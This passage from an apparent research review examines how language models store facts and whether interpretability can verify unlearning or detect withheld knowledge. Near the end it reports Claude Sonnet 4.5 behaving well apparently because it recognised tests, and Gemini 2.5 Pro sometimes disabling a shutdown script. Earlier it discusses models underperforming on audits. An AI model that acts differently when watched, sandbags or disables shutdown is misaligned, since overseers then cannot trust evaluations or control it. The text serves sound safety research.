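Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reached a higher figure by measuring something different. A model that can do arithmetic may give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorised it, so they subtract whatever a model could get from general patterns. If $X$ is the training data, $G$ the general patterns behind it and $M$ the trained model, the amount memorised is

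$$H(X \mid G) - H(X \mid G, M)$$

where $H$ is the number of bits it takes to specify the data given what stands after the bar. To measure capacity, they trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Models of the GPT type stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The models in these capacity measurements had between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small chatbot's model.

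*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to estimate the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, combines the two better-known results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Capacity in bits per parameter is therefore not constant and is only a rough guide.

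At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. One megabyte of hazardous biology would be 0.05% of that, and the total would be the same if that megabyte held football results instead. Measuring the total before and after unlearning could not show whether the megabyte had been removed, because Morris and colleagues give their averages to within 0.1 bits per parameter, which amounts to 100 megabytes in a model of this size.

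Capacity could rule out knowledge only in a model too small to hold it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with fewer than 2 million parameters could not contain a full megabyte (8 million bits) of information, though it could still contain any single fact from it. Even this argument needs a true upper limit on capacity, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* points out that its measured maxima are amounts that models did store and do not establish an upper limit for the architecture.

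Capacity research helps most with the question of whether an account holds for other models. Given enough training, Allen-Zhu and Li's three model families all stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when the researchers removed the MLP layers. So attention weights can hold facts about as efficiently as MLPs, and searching only a model's MLPs can't show that it lacks a particular fact.

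### Dividing up the weights

An inventory of a model's knowledge would require splitting its weights into parts that someone can examine one at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with parameter decomposition. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

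$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each component $c$ detects one direction, $V_c$, in the incoming vector and adds another direction, $U_c$, to the output. A matrix can have more components than rows, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates which components the model needs for each token. Training reduces the number of components marked as needed, while requiring the model's output to stay the same when the others are partly or wholly switched off, in any combination. The researchers cannot try every combination, so they use random ones and ones chosen adversarially to change the output the most.

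The requirement rules out one way to match the model everywhere without explaining anything about it. For each training text, someone could invent a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that text. But these components would interfere with one another as soon as two were on together, so the decomposition would fail the test.

The team applied the method to a model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 28 million of these, leaving out the ones that convert between tokens and vectors. They found about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. Many of the components have a recognisable role, but the detailed case studies concern pronouns, closing brackets and similar patterns, so they provide little evidence about stored facts.

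The decomposition also loses a good deal of the model's performance. With only the components that the estimator marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its original training. An adversary given 20 steps to choose which of the other components to switch off changed the output moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. Given 320 steps, it changed the output by 40. Components that the estimator marks as unneeded for a text can therefore still alter the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, since an adversary can exploit random interference that hardly matters in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

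The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the paper's approach as more or less ready for models people care about. One reader replied that the approach assumes each component matters for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits behind deception might be active on many. Single facts fit this assumption much better, because a model rarely needs any particular fact.

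It is also hard to show that a model lacks a fact if the model would rarely need it. The researchers count a component as active if its average importance is above one in a million. Suppose one component holds the founding year of an obscure organisation, and the model needs it on one token in ten million. Its average importance would be at most 10⁻⁷, so it would be counted as inactive. The fact could also be in the remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small and treats as unneeded. Parameter decomposition has an advantage over every method that reads hidden states, because the components and the remainder add up exactly to the weights. A complete search would therefore be possible in principle, if researchers could tell what each component does on texts outside the data they used.

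How close research is to a general account of stored knowledge depends on the model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimer (2026) studied a transformer in which few connections carry weight, which should make it easier to understand. They could give only 12–31% of its weights a single short description of their purpose.

Loss curvature offers another way to divide up the weights. It measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when someone shifts the weights in a given direction $v$. If $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error on text $i$, the average curvature over $n$ texts is

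$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v^\top H_i v$$

A direction that the model uses for grammar affects almost every text, so its average curvature is high. If the model uses a direction only to recite one document, the average over a million documents is a millionth of the value for that document. Sorting directions by curvature should therefore separate general computation from memorised material, and deleting the flattest directions should harm the model's recitation before its reasoning.

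The method would help to distinguish kinds of knowledge, but it could not show that a model lacks a fact. A flat direction may hold a rare fact or nothing at all, and a direction that holds a fact looks empty if none of the texts used in the calculation depend on that fact. A hazardous fact also looks the same as a harmless one that is equally rare, and facts that appear in thousands of documents do not necessarily lie in flat directions.

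Recitation may also have mechanisms of its own. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found small circuits for it in a model with 125 million parameters. The circuits that stop recitation worked across Wikipedia, code, emails and web pages, while those that start it were more specific to one type of text. An unlearning method might strengthen the circuits that stop recitation, and the model would then recite less while its weights stored as much as before.

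### Building a fact store by hand

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by designing the store themselves. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a Stanford Hazy Research project by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, constructs MLPs that hold a chosen list of facts. Each fact is a pair of vectors, such as one for "France" and one for "Paris", and the MLP must return the second when given the first.

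Their MLP has two parts. An encoder turns each incoming vector into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into the right answer vector. The code can be short because random projections keep even a large set of vectors distinguishable in few dimensions, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. For $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers, specifying all the answers takes

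$$F \log_2 F \text{ bits}$$

and the construction needs a number of parameters that grows at the same rate. For a million facts this is about 20 million bits, or 10 million parameters at 2 bits each. Earlier constructions needed over a hundred times as many parameters as trained MLPs, even under idealised conditions.

A hand-built MLP shows one way an MLP could store facts, but trained MLPs may do it differently. Still, a single measure of how tightly the answer vectors are packed predicted the capacity of both hand-built and trained MLPs, with an R² above 0.97. Spreading the answer vectors apart let an MLP hold more facts but made it harder for a transformer to learn to use them.

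In a one-layer transformer, the constructed MLPs gave more than 99% correct recall. Swapping one trained fact-storing MLP for another that held different facts made the transformer give the new answers without further training, and changed its error on other tokens by less than 3%.

A store that can be unplugged like this comes closest to supporting a claim that a model lacks a fact. If all of a model's facts are in one block, a developer can replace the block with one built from an approved list, and anything not on the list is gone. The guarantee comes from controlling what goes in, as it does with data filtering. But to stop the transformer from learning the facts elsewhere, the team had to remove the connections that carry information around the MLP and freeze parts of attention, which would otherwise have served as a second store. In an ordinary transformer, which has dozens of layers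 and none of these restrictions, replacing one block would not show that the other layers lack the fact. The team expects that researchers can relax the restrictions but has not yet shown it.

### Following facts through training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, along with the finished version. They used 160 facts from ten relations, such as the capital of a country or the director of a film. For each token, they traced the output back through the model and kept the attention heads and MLPs that contributed more than a set amount. They then sorted these components by whether they contribute to text in general, names, one relation or single facts.

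The number of attention heads that took part rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads for general text came first, and heads for single relations and facts increased later. MLPs kept their roles more consistently than heads did. The model ranked the right answer first for 80% of facts about places by training step 25,000, but didn't reach 80% for people's names until step 70,000.

Heads for single facts changed the most. The set in the last snapshot before the finished model had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the training happened between these two versions, since the snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model after 2.7 trillion. Even so, the heads behind a fact can change while the model continues to answer correctly, so a developer who located a fact in one version would have to check again after any substantial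 training.

The study adds to what we know about where facts are stored and how models use them, but snapshots alone cannot show where a fact came from. To trace a change in the model to the texts that caused it, researchers need a training corpus in which they can look up every mention of a person or place, including mentions by nickname or pronoun. They could then count how often the World Health Organization had appeared in training before the model first gave the year 1948. They could also find facts that never appear in the corpus. This would support a claim that the model lacks those facts, provided, as with data filtering, that the search misses nothing. Few developers publish their training data, so for most models only the developer could attempt this.

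Large training sets make it harder to find what a model has memorised. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise on average about 0.002 bits per token. They predict that for most modern models, nobody can reliably tell from the model whether an average document was in its training data.

### Names that give access to facts

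A model might store its facts in many places and still reach them through a few. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They gave seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored every MLP neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

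where $z$ is the neuron's activity compared with its normal level. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly whatever the phrase asks about. For 99% of 200 popular names, the best neuron in the model Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers.

Multiplying the activity of the model's neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced its recall of facts about him to 12% of the normal level and left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The same test worked for 131 of the 200 names. In a second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average hidden state of all the names, and activated the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was then among the model's top five words for 63% of the questions that it could answer with the name present, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong neuron. Misspellings, acronyms and translations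 of a name usually led to the same neuron.

This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's finding that no single neuron looks up everything about an athlete. The models differ, and Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects outside Qwen2.5-7B. Their interventions were also strong. Multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's normal contribution instead of only removing it, and in the second test they chose the strength separately for each name. Both results could hold if one neuron is enough to identify a person and many others supply the facts. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as giving access to facts stored elsewhere.

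The work mainly contributes to a general account by studying how a model gets from a name to its facts. It covers only popular names, and the neurons are not fully specific to one name. In the published list, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The method also can't show that a model lacks knowledge. No neuron passed the test for 69 of the names, including California, Italy and George Washington, yet the model very probably knows something about them. Silencing a neuron only suppresses the facts behind it, which stay in the weights.

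A model may recall a fact perfectly but be unable to combine it with other facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts when asked directly, but answered only 5–18% of the questions that required combining two facts. For example, a model might learn which country a city is in and know that country's capital, but fail when asked for the capital of the country where the city is located.

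The researchers then copied the hidden state at the name from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 18–54%. Copying a hidden state from an unrelated fact helped much less. Copying worked best from early and late layers into middle ones, so the information seems to be present but in the wrong layers for combining facts. Training doesn't correct this, because once a model gives the right direct answer there is little error left to learn from. When the researchers added a training term that pulls the middle-layer state towards a later one, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models.

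The best layers for copying were chosen using the correct answers, so the figures after copying are an upper limit. In the largest Qwen model, accuracy rose from 12% to 39% when the model reasoned in writing, compared with 50% for copying. All the facts came from extra training, and facts from a model's main training may be better connected. The experiment adds another reason not to trust failure as a sign that a fact is absent, since a tester who asked only chained questions would have concluded that most of the facts were missing.

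### What a full inventory would have to exclude

The table compares these lines of work. Loss curvature is not in it because the argument above does not depend on a particular model.

| Line of work | Models | Parts it helps with | What it covers | Could it support absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | GPT-type and similar models, mostly small | Validity for other models | Simple facts and random strings, only as a total | Only if a model is too small to hold the information |
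| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | Location; use | 28 million of one small model's weights | In principle, after a complete and robust search |
| Constructed fact stores | One-layer transformers | Location; kinds | Pairs of a key and an answer | Yes, if the design keeps facts out of other parts |
| Tracing through training | 7 billion parameters | Location; use | 160 facts in ten relations | Only with a complete search of the training data |
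| Access through names | 7 to 8 billion parameters | Use; location | 200 popular names | No |
| Recall without use | 1 to 8 billion parameters | Use | Facts from extra training | No |

None of these studies covers skills or procedures in any depth, and those that come nearest to supporting absence used the smallest or most unusual models. Combining them would be hard for that reason, but a combination of capacity and decomposition could in theory do something that neither does alone. If researchers knew the most that a model can hold, $C$, and had identified the content of an amount $A$, then the hidden remainder would be at most

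$$C - A$$

To rule out one hidden megabyte in a model that holds 2 gigabytes, researchers would have to identify 99.95% of its contents. They would also have to prove that the model holds no more than 2 gigabytes. That figure comes from measurements of what models typically store after ordinary training, but 8 billion weights of 16 bits each could in principle encode 16 gigabytes, so a complete list of the 2 gigabytes could leave up to 14 gigabytes unexplained.

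## Can circuit work, one task at a time, meet these safety needs?

A developer might be able to make a model forget some facts by finding the components that look them up and changing only those, without a theory of everything the model stores. Several groups have tried this since 2024, with mixed results. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much such work can do for safety without a general account.

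### Changing the components that look a fact up

The best evidence that circuit work can help comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts two ways of choosing which components to train. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, picks the components with the largest effect on the model's answer. Fact lookup picks the MLPs that add the attribute to the subject's hidden state, even if they hardly affect the answer directly. The researchers expected output tracing to favour the later components that extract an attribute and put it into the required form. Training those would leave the attribute in the hidden state, so a question in another format might still elicit it.

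They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on the athletes from Fact Finding and on CounterFact. In the main task, they trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and the right one for everyone else. In another, they replaced the sport of every athlete in one sport with golf. On CounterFact, they replaced 16 or 64 answers with false ones. Training changed only the chosen components and minimised

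$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

where the three terms measure how badly the model gives the new answers, recalls the other facts and predicts ordinary text.

All the methods worked on questions in the format used for training, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. On the main athlete task, models trained at the lookup layers beat all the others by more than 40% at giving the new answer. Lookup training also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. On the golf task, it did only slightly better than the other methods.

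In another task, Guo and colleagues tried to remove a fact without replacing it, by training models to stop giving the sport of any basketball player. Attribution patching, which appears in the table, is a fast approximation to causal tracing.

| Components trained | Still right, original format | Still right, multiple choice | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
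| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random choice | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |

The attribution patching result is clearly suppression, since the model never gave the sport in one format and usually gave it in the other. Lookup training did far better, but only moderately better than training the whole model. Its 11% accuracy is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the training may have taught the model to avoid the answer "basketball" rather than to forget who plays it.

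For the relearning test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at components found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. This is the paper's most important result for safety, but the appendix weakens it by reporting that models edited throughout, or at random components, were "competitive" with those edited at the lookup layers. A developer who ignored localisation might therefore do nearly as well. The test groups were also small, at 8 or 32 athletes. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is lower than guessing among three sports would give, so the retrained models were probably still repeating the false answers. On CounterFact, no model relearned more than 7%, and the researchers concluded that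 the test was too weak to compare the methods there.

Probes gave similar results. After the components found by output tracing were trained, a probe in early layers could still read the true sport of nearly all the edited athletes. It read the true sport least often after lookup training, but in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all the MLPs worked about as well as lookup training. Probes had also helped to choose the lookup layers, so this test is not fully independent of the method it supports.

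The researchers found the lookup layers by hand, and each dataset needed its own procedure. For the athletes, they trained a probe at every layer and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest, which were 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. They couldn't do this for CounterFact, because its answers do not fall into a few categories. Instead, they found the components that directly raise the right answer's score, then the MLPs that feed those components. A developer who wants to remove a different kind of knowledge might have to invent another procedure. The researchers also saw attention heads that affected how the model represented an athlete's sport, but left them out because earlier work attributed most of the lookup to MLPs. The lookup components they chose for just 16 CounterFact facts contain 1.1 billion parameters, so those layers must hold much more than these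 facts.

### Whether it helps to know the true location

Guo and colleagues could only infer where their models stored a fact. Later studies avoided this problem by choosing where to store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the part of TOFU that the models should keep. They then taught the models the forget set by changing only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors, the vectors that individual neurons add to the hidden state. To make the models unlearn the forget set, they changed either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

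The balance between forgetting and retaining was about the same whether or not the right place was known, with no significant difference across four unlearning objectives (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate comparison, three existing localisation methods did slightly worse than choosing vectors at random. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

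Their result also supports a different conclusion, that changing the other 10% suppressed the facts, by Deeb and Roger's definition. The vectors that had learned the forget set did not change, so the facts were still in the weights. The scores measured what the model would output, so the suppressed model scored as highly as the one whose storage the researchers had changed. The main experiments did not include a relearning test, which might have distinguished the two models.

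*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning methods change the right weights. The researchers taught models of 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups, three to be forgotten and three kept. They set aside some of the weights as a storage area, and each group's details could change only its own random 5% of those weights. They use AUROC to measure how well signs of unlearning separate the weights in the storage area from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

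SimNPO suppressed the email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as any method, but it scored 0.515 on them. Two methods designed to locate knowledge before changing it were no more precise. Boglioni and colleagues then gave a simple method the true storage locations, and this "oracle" scored 0.915. To test relearning, they trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no more resistant than SimNPO to leaking phone numbers and other numerical details.

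These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Changing the right weights seems to matter little for what a model says immediately after unlearning, but it may matter for what later training brings back. The evidence for the second point is weak, because the oracle differed from SimNPO in its training objective as well as its location, so location may explain only part of its advantage. Developers of ordinary models also don't know the true locations. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that it may be better to confine sensitive training data to chosen parameters from the start.

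A developer who could locate a fact still would not know where best to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in known sets of parameters. A localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981), but the set that stored the fact was the better one to train for only 17 of 36 targets. Training low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model's own, gave the better result for 35 of the 36, largely regardless of where the fact was stored.

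Qian and colleagues therefore rank each group of weights $g$ by what the planned unlearning step would do there:

$$s(g) = \frac{F_g - \max(R_g, P_g, 0)}{|N_g| + \epsilon}$$

$F_g$ is the predicted forgetting, $R_g$ and $P_g$ are the predicted damage to retained knowledge and to other protected behaviour, and $N_g$ is the effect on neutral text. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula doesn't refer to storage, and the best weights to train depend on the objective. The researchers chose equally large sets for NPO and SimNPO, and these shared only about a quarter of their members. So a developer can decide where to train without a theory of storage. But the researchers compare results by how much a model forgets and how much else it loses, which doesn't show whether the fact has left the weights.

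Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, tried to check the weights. In two open models, they identified hundreds of parameter vectors that each encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly disabling a vector removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it. Such a test can expose suppression that questioning the model would miss, but it can't certify removal because it covers only the traces that researchers have found.

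### Sparse autoencoders and hazardous knowledge

The studies above used athletes, invented authors and invented people. The main attempts to unlearn hazardous knowledge with interpretability have used sparse autoencoders, which need no circuit and are meant to provide a readable label for each thing that a developer switches off. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) hoped that this approach would make developers more confident that a model had really unlearned something.

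They used two versions of Gemma with about 2 billion parameters and the biology questions from WMDP. To make sure a model already knew the answers, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. One model got 560 of 1,273 questions right in the standard order, but only 172 in all 24. The researchers then looked for features that were often active on the unwanted texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it became active.

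One such feature responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on the test question. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with more than 99% probability, and this worked in 19 of the 24 orders. If the model had relied on the feature for its answer, setting it to zero should have done some damage, so the negative value probably works by pushing the hidden state somewhere new. With 10 to 20 features, the method unlearned a significant share of the questions, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects more than RMU did. It affected the prediction of ordinary web text less than RMU did.

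Later work improved these results. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a modified version that preserves safe knowledge better. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports a score of 29.6% on the biology questions, close to guessing, against 50.0% for RMU. The size of that advantage is unclear because RMU's results vary so much between studies; in the stress tests described earlier, RMU brought a Llama model down to 25%.

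Better scores do not address the main problem, which is that a model can score close to chance on hazardous questions while its weights store everything they did before. As Farrell and colleagues point out, their method changes only the hidden states, so the original knowledge is still in the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) treats a large drop on WMDP's computer security questions as the sign of success and adds tests with adversarial prompts. But *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports such a drop, from 43.1% to 26.5%, without changing any weights, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by less than one percentage point.

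### Why circuits do not add up to absence

Suppose researchers had found a circuit for every fact in a forget set, and a developer disabled them all. This still wouldn't show that the facts were gone. The usual test of a circuit is whether it can do its task when the rest of the model is off. Unlearning needs the reverse test, of whether the rest of the model can still produce the fact when the circuit is off. If $M_C$ is the model reduced to its circuit $C$, and $M_{\setminus C}$ is the model without it, the two claims about a fact $f$ are

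$$M_C(x) \text{ gives } f \text{ for every } x \in T, \qquad M_{\setminus C}(x) \text{ gives } f \text{ for no } x \in X$$

$T$ is the set of prompts the researchers chose, and $X$ contains every prompt anyone might use. The first claim can be true while the second is false, even if researchers prove the first for a thousand circuits.

There is good reason to think the rest of the model can often produce the fact. When Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components behind one question format, accuracy on the same facts in other formats hardly fell. Hochman and colleagues found a second path through the layers for about four-fifths of the facts they tested. Models also show self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled one, so it is hard to tell from such experiments what the disabled component normally does.

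Even very good coverage of each fact would leave gaps in a large set. If researchers found every path to a fact 99% of the time, and their failures were independent, the chance of finding every path to all of 1,000 facts would be

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

and they should expect to miss a path for about ten of them.

Circuit studies are also hard to apply to an unlearned model, because they start from prompts that the model answers correctly, and there are none once it has stopped answering. Researchers would have to find the circuit in the original model and look for the same components in the unlearned one. But those components may have changed roles during unlearning, as attention heads did between OLMo's training snapshots.

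The same argument is even stronger for withheld knowledge, since nobody has a list of tasks to find circuits for. It hardly applies to eliciting latent knowledge, because the aim there is to find the source of a single answer. A circuit that traced the answer back to what the model computed about the world, or to its prediction of what a person would believe, would be useful even if it explained nothing else.

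### When partial coverage might be enough

A single circuit may cover a whole class of facts. Guo and colleagues used the same group of layers for all 1,567 of their athletes, rather than a separate circuit for each. If every fact about a named person passed through the same few layers, a developer could check those layers instead of thousands of circuits. On CounterFact, they also edited 64 facts in four rounds of 16, and the result held up slightly better on multiple-choice questions than when they edited all 64 at once. This gives some support to working through a large forget set in batches.

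However, the lookup layers serve a whole class of facts, harmless ones as well as unwanted ones, so a developer who finds the layers still doesn't know which of their weights hold a particular fact. The evidence about sports also supports few conclusions about other classes, and nobody has shown that a model looks up procedures in the same layers.

Another reply is that safety rarely requires proof. A circuit check could complement tests of behaviour if the two miss different facts. In the earlier example of testing 50 facts out of 1,000 and finding none, a test that detects a surviving fact half the time leaves room for up to about 116 survivors. Adding an independent internal check that also works half the time raises the detection rate to

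$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

and lowers the limit to about 77. The gain depends on independence. An internal check might well find facts that no question brings out, and this is the best reason to use one. But if both checks fail on a fact because the model reaches it by an unusual path, the second adds nothing.

This kind of limit could be enough for a closed model but is much less reassuring for one whose weights are public. Nobody has measured how often circuit checks and behavioural tests miss the same facts, so the 77 illustrates what combining them could achieve and is not an estimate for any real model.

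### Leaving the lookup unexplained

Some researchers, including Lawrence Chan, think safety doesn't need an explanation of how facts are stored. In a comment on the posts by Nanda and colleagues, Chan gave pure memorisation as a major reason to doubt that anyone will explain a large model completely. For example, models can often recite canary strings, which are arbitrary sequences of characters that developers place in documents to check whether a model trained on them. These strings have no internal structure for researchers to discover. Chan hopes that no interesting reasoning depends mainly on such memorisation. If he is right, researchers might be able to recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous ability without ever learning how the model builds up those facts, or even what they all are.

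This would help most with eliciting latent knowledge. In the vault example, someone who recognised the circuit that computes whether the diamond is still there might be able to read the result without knowing how the model stores its facts about transistors. Circuit work would do little to verify unlearning. A developer could disable a circuit that uses a hazardous fact, but the fact would stay in the weights, where another circuit could use it or later training could make it accessible again. For withheld knowledge, an auditor might recognise a circuit that makes a model underperform on tests, provided the circuit is active during the audit. Chan's hope seems least likely to hold for abilities such as laboratory work, which can depend on many practical details that a model has memorised.

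Nanda and colleagues rely on a similar hope. They advise treating the lookup as a table and studying the representations it produces, because they expect most safety-relevant computation to happen in the middle and later layers. Mechanistic unlearning is partly consistent with this advice, since Guo and colleagues also left the lookup unexplained. They needed to know which layers perform it, and probes were enough to find those layers for the athletes.

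Studying representations is well suited to eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to read a model's conclusion about the current input. It can also show that unlearning has failed, as when a probe still finds an athlete's sport after unlearning. But it misses facts that no tested prompt calls up, so it can't confirm that unlearning worked or that a model has no hidden knowledge.

### The pragmatic turn

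In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Fact Finding gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. The team now judges research by performance on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal.

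Sparse autoencoders were one cause of the disappointment. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and mostly measured how accurately they rebuilt hidden states with few active features. It says it learned much more once it tried to put them to use. They did poorly at unlearning, and probes built on their features by and large did not carry over better to new kinds of data, though the team had predicted they would. They were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. For instance, some features are active on the names of people and things the model has stored facts about, and others on unfamiliar names. Strengthening the first kind could make a model invent an answer, while strengthening the second could make it reply that it did not know.

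An auditor could use that discovery, because a model's denial that it knows anything about an organisation looks suspicious if its "known name" feature is active. The auditor would have to think of the organisation first, and the signal would not reveal what the model knows. The model might also recognise the name without having the particular fact. Still, this is an example of how partial understanding could help to detect withheld knowledge without a general account.

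The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The researchers found a problem that the ordinary tests missed, even though they understood the model very incompletely.

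Even in this successful case, researchers have to rule out side effects, because changing hidden states could itself cause misbehaviour. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but without bringing out the misbehaviour. Someone who had tried only those directions might have judged the model safe.

The new approach does not always involve a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and tried clearer instructions. The cause turned out to be confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. This fits the results on secret-keeping models, where text-only methods usually did better than methods that read hidden states.

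### What proxy tasks leave out

Google DeepMind argues that proxy tasks can test understanding directly, in response to the common objection that these tasks are narrow measures and that judging interpretability by them neglects understanding. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether others can discover it, or predict how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. The team also accepts that optimising too hard for a proxy can defeat its purpose. A lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

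Lindsey is more cautious about proxy tasks, though his team's work is one of the examples above. He finds them useful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the research. One project under him began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant persona is. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the hidden states associated with the persona, and only then turned it into measurable tasks.

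The objection matters most when safety depends on a model lacking certain knowledge, as when an auditor wants to clear a model after finding nothing. Researchers could build a proxy task for this from the facts planted in Boglioni and colleagues' models. But a method that finds every planted fact may still miss facts from a model's original training, and no score on the task can rule that out. Proxy tasks are more informative for eliciting latent knowledge and detecting withheld knowledge, because a method that reveals something real is useful even if it misses other things.

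The strongest argument for ambitious reverse engineering is that a method that explains only selected behaviour can't support a safety claim about everything in a model's weights, however many tasks it solves. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition at least has the right scope, since its components and remainder add up to the weights. A complete explanation might also apply to situations that no proxy task covers, such as a model that conceals its knowledge in a way nobody has trained into a test model.

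The project may still fail. Bushnaq and colleagues could not fully account for a model with 67 million parameters, and the Google DeepMind team sees no sign that the approximation error in sparse autoencoders is going away. The DeepMind team does not rule out success with more time and investment, but it calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would usually do more good on proxy tasks.

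Part of the disagreement is about time. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of human-level general AI within two to five. People who expect it to take longer have more reason to support research that may take decades. Even those who share the team's timeline could still accept that only a complete account would show that a model isn't withholding knowledge, and conclude that developers will have to decide without one.
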